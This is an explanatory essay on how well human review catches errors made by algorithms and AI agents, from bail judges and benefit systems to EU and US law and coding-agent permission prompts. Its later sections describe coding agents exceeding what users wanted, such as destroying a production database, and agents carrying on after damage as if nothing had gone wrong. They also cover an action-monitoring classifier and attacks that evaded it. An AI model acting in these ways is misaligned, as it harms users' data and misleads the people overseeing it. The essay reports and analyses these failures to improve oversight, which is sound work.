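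Holding judges to account more strictly may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it.

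### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20, and in the most serious cases they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault fed the software some wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

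Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others, so the workers had mostly chosen the right cases to investigate.

They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the software flagged for investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The other 43% doesn't show how often they caught the mistake, since some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway. But it is notable that they overrode any flags, because doing so meant asking a supervisor.

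The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score before the software arrived, and workers hired later might not have that skill. The score came with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. Examiners who worked with Michigan's MiDAS system, by contrast, had followed the same rules as the software.

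The best reviewers had facts that the machine lacked or had got wrong, and knew which of those facts predicted the outcome. Extra information alone isn't enough. The hiring managers had interviewed their applicants, and the weaker judges had seen defendants in court, but both seem to have been misled by what they saw. A manager approving an invoice might get a useful fact by phoning the supplier about its new bank account. Relying on a feeling that the supplier seems honest would be closer to the weaker judges' mistakes.

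### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

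The result depended on who was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than leaving the AI alone. One team had used the same AI accuracy and the same screen for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |
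| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

These experiments tested older AI systems, and the losses may already have been shrinking. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average effect in the studies from 2022–23 was no longer clearly positive or negative. But the same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same pattern as the earlier experiments. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits, and the 0.35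 figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. In the update, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments weren't designed to test whether dividing the work was the cause.

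Most of these experiments treat all mistakes of a given kind as equally bad, so they don't show that an AI should act without approval. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten harmless deletions but stops one that would have destroyed a customer database has lowered the agent's accuracy, yet her review was still worthwhile. If the agent is better than she is at the task, however, there must be another reason to require her approval, such as a fact that only she can check.

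### Citigroup's $81 trillion ledger error

Checking before an action isn't always better than checking afterwards. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), drawing on Financial Times reporting, reports that in April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it. Although this was a human mistake in a manual process, the checks resemble those for a machine's decisions.

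A third employee noticed a problem in the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. The first two employees were looking at one of the day's many transactions, while the third was looking at the balances, where $81 trillion was hard to overlook. The trader who stopped Citigroup's mistaken share sale in 2022 also saw the error in the firm's positions.

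The later check was sufficient only because the money had moved between two of Citigroup's own ledgers. The bank said that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. If someone had mistakenly sent $81,000 to a fraudster, 90 minutes might have been too long. A check on results can therefore replace approval for actions that the company can reverse, but a payment to an outsider needs a limit or a review beforehand. For an $81 trillion credit, a hard limit would have been cheaper and more reliable than review by either of the two people who missed the error.

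### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that weak review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee these systems. In his reading, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of human oversight lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that the public might otherwise reject, and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the employee who signed off.

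Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before launch. Under those requirements, the Dutch tax administration could not have relied on officials who didn't know why its model had flagged a family.

The usual reply is that review fails because organisations design it badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that overseeing AI agents currently wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and make agents' actions easier to follow. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them practice at the underlying work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling the machine shouldn't hurt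 anyone's career, as it can when a manager counts cases per hour.

Allegheny County's experience shows that review can work in the right conditions, so Green's first step isn't true everywhere. But this doesn't refute his second step, because an untested redesign can reassure the public just as falsely as an untested approval button. Supporters of a redesign therefore need evidence that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

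### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-known remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. A manager might type in the amount and account number from the original invoice, and the software would compare them with the agent's version. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. However, the manager has to redo much of the agent's work, and she may cling to her own answer. The cadets and members of the public who rejected so much correct advice had also made their own identification first.

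People who read a case correctly on their own may still follow a machine's wrong recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast images and chose what to do next, with misleading AI estimates in some cases. They switched to the AI's wrong plan for the patient in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. Reviewers should therefore commit to an action as well as a reading of the facts.

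Another option is to send people only the cases that are more likely to be wrong. This should reduce fatigue, and the results from the Swedish mammograms suggest that it also weakens the prevalence effect. It raises the false-block rate too. Suppose a filter sends a reviewer 100 actions, half of them wrong. At the catch and false-alarm rates from the set in which half of the women had cancer, she would stop about ten more bad actions and block about 16 more good ones than at the rates from ordinary screening. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action.

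Showing the reviewer the filter's rating can undo some of the gain. When the Swedish study's radiologists reread their images with an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, they caught 75% of cancers instead of 81%, although they wrongly recalled only 14% of healthy women. The reviewer also never sees the cases that the filter wrongly lets through, so someone still has to check a random sample of everything it lets through.

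Some evidence suggests that people work better with AI when they see the consequences of their decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. In experiments with this feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without it, they did 0.17 standard deviations worse. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

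The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people also got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. People may find an explanation persuasive until they learn how often the AI is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task. Feedback is easy to give on invoices, since a supplier soon complains about a missing payment. It is much harder to give in bail cases, because a judge never learns what the people she jailed would have done if released.

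A company that adopts these remedies still won't know what share of errors its own reviewers catch. It can find out by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks occasionally add a wrong action to the queue of AI agents' actions awaiting approval, block it if the reviewer approves it, and record how many the reviewer stops. The paper reports no results for this method, but airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

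Planting 20 errors among a machine's recommendations quickly gives a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would stop about 12 of them, and one who catches 5% would stop about one. A more precise estimate takes longer. If a reviewer stops 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and planting those 100 errors at one per working day would take about five months.

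The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. Planting errors also changes how well she performs. If she reviews 60 actions a day and one in a thousand is really wrong, planting one a day makes errors nearly 18 times as common, and the prevalence effect suggests that she will catch a larger share of them. Her score may therefore hold only while the planting continues, which is a reason to keep doing it.

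Under the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose, a bank can't claim that people approve an agent's important actions just because the software asks for their approval. If the records show that reviewers accept almost everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself and justify its other safeguards on that basis.

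## When does the law require a person to decide?

Some laws require a person to make a decision even if nobody has measured how many errors that person catches. Such laws have to specify which decisions need a person and how much that person must do for the involvement to count. Lawmakers have mostly been clearer about the first than the second.

### Decisions that software may not make alone in the EU

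Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The article would apply to an AI agent that rejects job applicants by itself, but it doesn't apply to one that pays a packaging company's invoice, because that agent decides nothing about an individual.

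Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may automate a significant decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

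A person has to make or approve the decision before it takes effect unless an exception applies. Under the contract or consent exception, software can act immediately, and a person has to review the case only if the affected person asks. Review on request helps only those who ask for it, and most people accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system never appealed.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million under these rules, the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivate those whose ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the regulator examined the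 years 2018 to 2022 and said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

There is a reasonable case for suspending a driver at once if he might defraud passengers that evening, and for leaving a permanent ban to a person. But Article 22 has no exception for urgency, so a company that wants to suspend people automatically has to fit the suspension under one of the article's three exceptions.

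### How a credit score can be the decision

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm's software produce a score and another firm's employee act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

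The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its examples are broad, and the court held that it can include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, so this was not in dispute.
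3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The agency must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions, even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

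Its practical argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling depends heavily on the German court's finding about how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on this finding to settle whether a score counts as a decision, which was less clear than whether the other two conditions applied. The judgment gives no percentage, so a bank that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores can't be sure whether those scores count as decisions.

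Measuring how often the outcome follows the score is still useful, but it doesn't prove whether a person really made the decision. A careful loan officer may agree with an accurate score nearly every time, while a bank that wanted to look independent could approve a few low-scoring applicants at random.

### Britain's looser rule and the EU's unfinished one

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* presents them alongside the EU text. For most personal data, the new articles change the default from prohibiting automated decisions to allowing them. A UK lender can refuse a loan automatically without showing that automation is necessary or that the applicant agreed to it. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond, and give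 her a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data still face restrictions similar to the old ones.

In the terms used for AI agents, the UK has moved many decisions from prior approval to automatic execution with later review. This works reasonably well when a lender can grant a refused loan a week later, but less well if the applicant loses a house in the meantime or doesn't realise that complaining might help.

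The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the rewrite, and the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

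The dispute then narrowed to the word "necessary". On a strict reading, a lender that employs loan officers can hardly claim that it needs software to decide on a loan. The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would let the lender rely on the contract exception even though a person could have made the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the lender would have to use the least intrusive one. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention after the decision.

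That draft came off the Council's agenda after eight states, led by Germany, asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* explains. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on a position on 21 October 2026 and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

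### Refusals of health cover in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some of its rules for health insurers are stricter. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve a claim. Some people propose the same division of labour for benefits.

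Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", so the ban, as worded, also covers refusals made only partly by software. Arizona passed a law requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to people over 65. Federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review any refusal of care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it. Guidance issued by the federal agency in charge in February 2024 allows algorithms to assist, but the insurer must consider the individual patient. For example, it can't stop covering a patient's care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay just because software predicted she would leave sooner.

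The state laws leave a large gap. Many US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law largely exempts these employers' health plans from state insurance rules, and the plans cover more than half of workers with job-based health insurance.

### What makes a person's involvement real?

A company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", according to guidance that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

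The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers. Uber said its employees had reviewed the fraud findings against the drivers, but the court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. A lower court had accepted Uber's account two years earlier, so the outcome depended on how much proof the judges demanded.

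The UK's 2025 Act writes "meaningful human involvement" into law. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or don't count. They could rule out signing a list without reading it, or accept a weak form of review.

A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know how the software reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information she later received suggested that her credit was very good, so a court suspected that it didn't describe the real assessment.

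The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the resulting judgment, sets out what such a customer can demand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may help to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for a year instead of three months. If the company had recorded the wrong moving date, she would then know to correct it. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

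This right belongs to the customer, but the Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits did not themselves know why a model had flagged a family. The EU's AI Act comes closer to dealing with that problem.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on it, a tendency known as automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

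Making people aware of automation bias is a modest remedy. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms might still have followed them after a lecture on the bias. Changing what they saw, or when they saw it, would have been a more direct way to help.

The strictest part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

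How much the second person adds depends on how separate the two checks are. If the passer-by closely resembles the wanted person, both officers may make the same mistake, much as all three of Bybit's signers were fooled by the same false screen. The checks would be more independent if the officers looked at something other than the face, such as whether the wanted person is already in prison.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not bind anyone yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law separately after the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That law moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

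### The doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a case

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay for the test or procedure. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

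If finding an error takes five minutes on average, as in Lijo's example of checking AI drafts, a 1.2-second look catches 0.4% of errors. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 80 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology that used no AI, sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Reviewing claims after treatment does lower the stakes, though a patient can still get an unexpected bill. If the list is right, a doctor may have little to add to most refusals, but then the doctor's signature isn't protecting patients either. Cigna could have protected them better by auditing the list and paying small doubtful claims automatically.

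Before SB 1120, California already required a licensed professional to make refusals based on medical necessity. But if a law requires only a doctor's signature, a doctor can comply by clicking on fifty names without reading the files. SB 1120 also specifies what the doctor has to consider, and nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's batches would probably also fail the EU's guidance if they happened there.

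Two early court rulings suggest that an insurer can create a duty to have a person decide by promising it in a contract. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including claims based on health plans that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota allowed a similar argument against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. The company says its software only guides them. Both rulings took the patients' allegations as true, so neither established what the insurers had done.

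### Which rules ask whether the review works?

Most of these rules describe a good reviewer without asking for results.

| Rule | What it asks of the reviewer | What it asks for as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data | The company must be able to show that it complied, but no error rate |
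| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, or human intervention on request | No measure of performance |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Competence, training, authority and awareness of automation bias | The developer must test the system against the Act's requirements, with no set catch rate |
| California's SB 1120 | A licence, relevant expertise and attention to the patient's records | Periodic review of the software's performance and outcomes, but not of the doctors' |

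The AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence that oversight works, because the system must allow *effective* oversight and the developer has to test it against that requirement. A strict regulator could read this as a duty to try the system with real reviewers and count the errors they catch, while a lenient one could accept a working override button and a training manual. Under either reading, the organisation using the system would not learn how well its own staff perform when they are busy.

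In US financial regulation, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to review every year whether their automatic trading limits are effective. Nothing in the table clearly requires a similar review of whether human reviewers are effective, which supports Ben Green's complaint that governments rely on human oversight without showing that it works.

Legislators have some reason not to require organizations to measure how many of the software's mistakes their reviewers catch. The measurement requires knowing the right answers, which is hard for a loan that nobody granted, and a small employer that rejects thirty applicants a year would learn almost nothing from the figures. These problems don't excuse a large insurer, which already records how long each review takes, how often its doctors disagree with the software and how many refusals it reverses on appeal. A regulator could have asked Cigna for its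 average review time before journalists found that it was 1.2 seconds, which is too short for doctors to catch mistakes. A long average wouldn't prove that they were catching them.

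## Do approval prompts stop AI agents from doing harm?

Insurers and benefits agencies rarely know how many of their software's mistakes their reviewers catch. Developers of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have begun to measure this. In a test Anthropic ran with 1,053 people, most approved a dangerous command that an automatic check would have stopped. Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, so its result needs to be compared with evidence from other sources.

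### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests. When the model proposes a command that deletes a folder, the harness can run it, block it, or show the user a permission prompt and wait for an answer.

A single task can involve hundreds of commands, so users can write allow-rules that approve one type of command in advance. A rule for a tool that tidies the layout of code is fairly harmless, but a rule for all Python programs permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Users who write such a broad rule probably don't realise how much it allows.

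Such rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its agent, Claude Code, had written a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Almost all of them had a rule at least as broad as the Python example. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Many users therefore never saw a prompt for the commands that could do the most damage.

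### How an automatic check replaces the prompt

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative to approval prompts. Auto mode first allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to a second language model that can block them. Auto mode disables very broad allow-rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass this check.

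The check compares each of the agent's actions with what the user authorised. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read, so a persuasive excuse or instructions an attacker has hidden in a file can't influence the check directly. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work within a project), the check should stop it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

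When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. This safeguard is weaker than a hard limit because a language model first has to recognise the forbidden action.

The check has a quick first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

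| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage interrupts the agent far less often but lets more harm through. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and each wrongly blocked action costs 50 cents in delay. Using the quick stage alone would then be better if a harmful action cost more than about $390 on average. A developer experimenting with a copy of some data might never lose that much, but one working on a live customer database could lose far more.

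In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A careful user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any harmful actions that neither the employee nor later review caught.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users who want to approve each action now generally have to change a setting.

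### The test with 1,053 people

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the firm was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the automatic check's decisions on the same commands.

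| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check stopped 89% of the commands, while people stopped 13.6%. People stopped about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the check's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue may explain that fall, but it doesn't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts might keep their catch rate closer to 17%, which would still be poor. Since the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, many testers probably approved them without reading.

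### What a person adds after the check

A company might want to keep human approval to catch commands that the check misses, but people tended to miss the same ones, as in the breast X-ray example. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that it missed. They stopped six (5.2%). If the commands are treated as independent, a number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

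People and the check together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If one in a thousand of an agent's actions were dangerous, then at the rates in this test people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check missed. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about 244 hours and cost about $14,600 at $60 an hour.

Some commands could do far more than $14,600 of damage, so the approvals might still be worth the money. But if Anthropic improved the check enough to catch a tenth of the commands it missed, that would stop about 12 more, twice as many as human approval added.

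These figures describe people who answer every prompt. A reviewer who received only a few requests a day could give each one more attention. She could also have information that the check lacks, such as whether a colleague is still using the database. The testers had little such information because they worked in an environment the researchers had set up for the study.

### How far to trust the comparison

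Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent needs fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't risking their own work. A developer might look harder at a command that threatens her own project, although she might also be busier and more distracted than someone who knows she is being evaluated.

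Data from ordinary use can't show whether approval prompts stop harm. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, because most are for safe commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It used a model to grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

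Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the result. Those flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could equally favour auto mode.

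Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. In its earlier engineering post, the company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Outside firms have tested the check with deliberate attacks. It missed some of them, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response. Willison would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. That protects the user even when both the person and the check miss a dangerous command.

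### When the prompt doesn't show the damage

Prompts can also fail when users pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. It attributes 105 of these partly to a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information. A few cases involved both.

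A prompt usually shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effect. Running a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Rules that block commands have the same weakness. If a user forbids the standard command for deleting files, an agent can delete them with a line of Python instead.

Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

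Public reports can't show how often agents damage files or how often prompts prevent it, because a user who loses a whole drive is probably more likely to report it than one who rejects a bad deletion at the prompt.

As an alternative, the researchers built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, and the user then reviews a list of the files it changed. The agent still needs the user's permission to read sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be made secret again. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup, and users had to respond less often. The system covers only files on the user's computer, so it can't take back an email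 or restore a cloud database.

### The engineer who read the plan and let it run

The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost such a database in February 2026, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began creating duplicates of his existing systems.

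Grigorev noticed a surprisingly long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old file across. He didn't notice that the agent then replaced the current file with the old one. The agent next proposed removing the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, saying that Terraform had created them. He thought this was logical and didn't stop it.

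But the file now described the live systems of his online-course platform. The command deleted those systems, a database of two and a half years of students' work, and the database's automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Another approval prompt might not have helped, because Grigorev had already read what the agent intended to do and found it reasonable. He needed to know what the command would delete. Earlier that evening, he had noticed the first mistake when he saw a list of effects. A warning that the command would delete a live database with more than 1.9 million rows of students' answers might have alerted him to this one too.

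Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. The deletion protection and backups could still save his data if he misread another plan.

### Reviewing plans, single actions and finished work

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often they catch harmful plans. Approving a plan also can't prevent a mistake the agent makes later, such as replacing Terraform's file.

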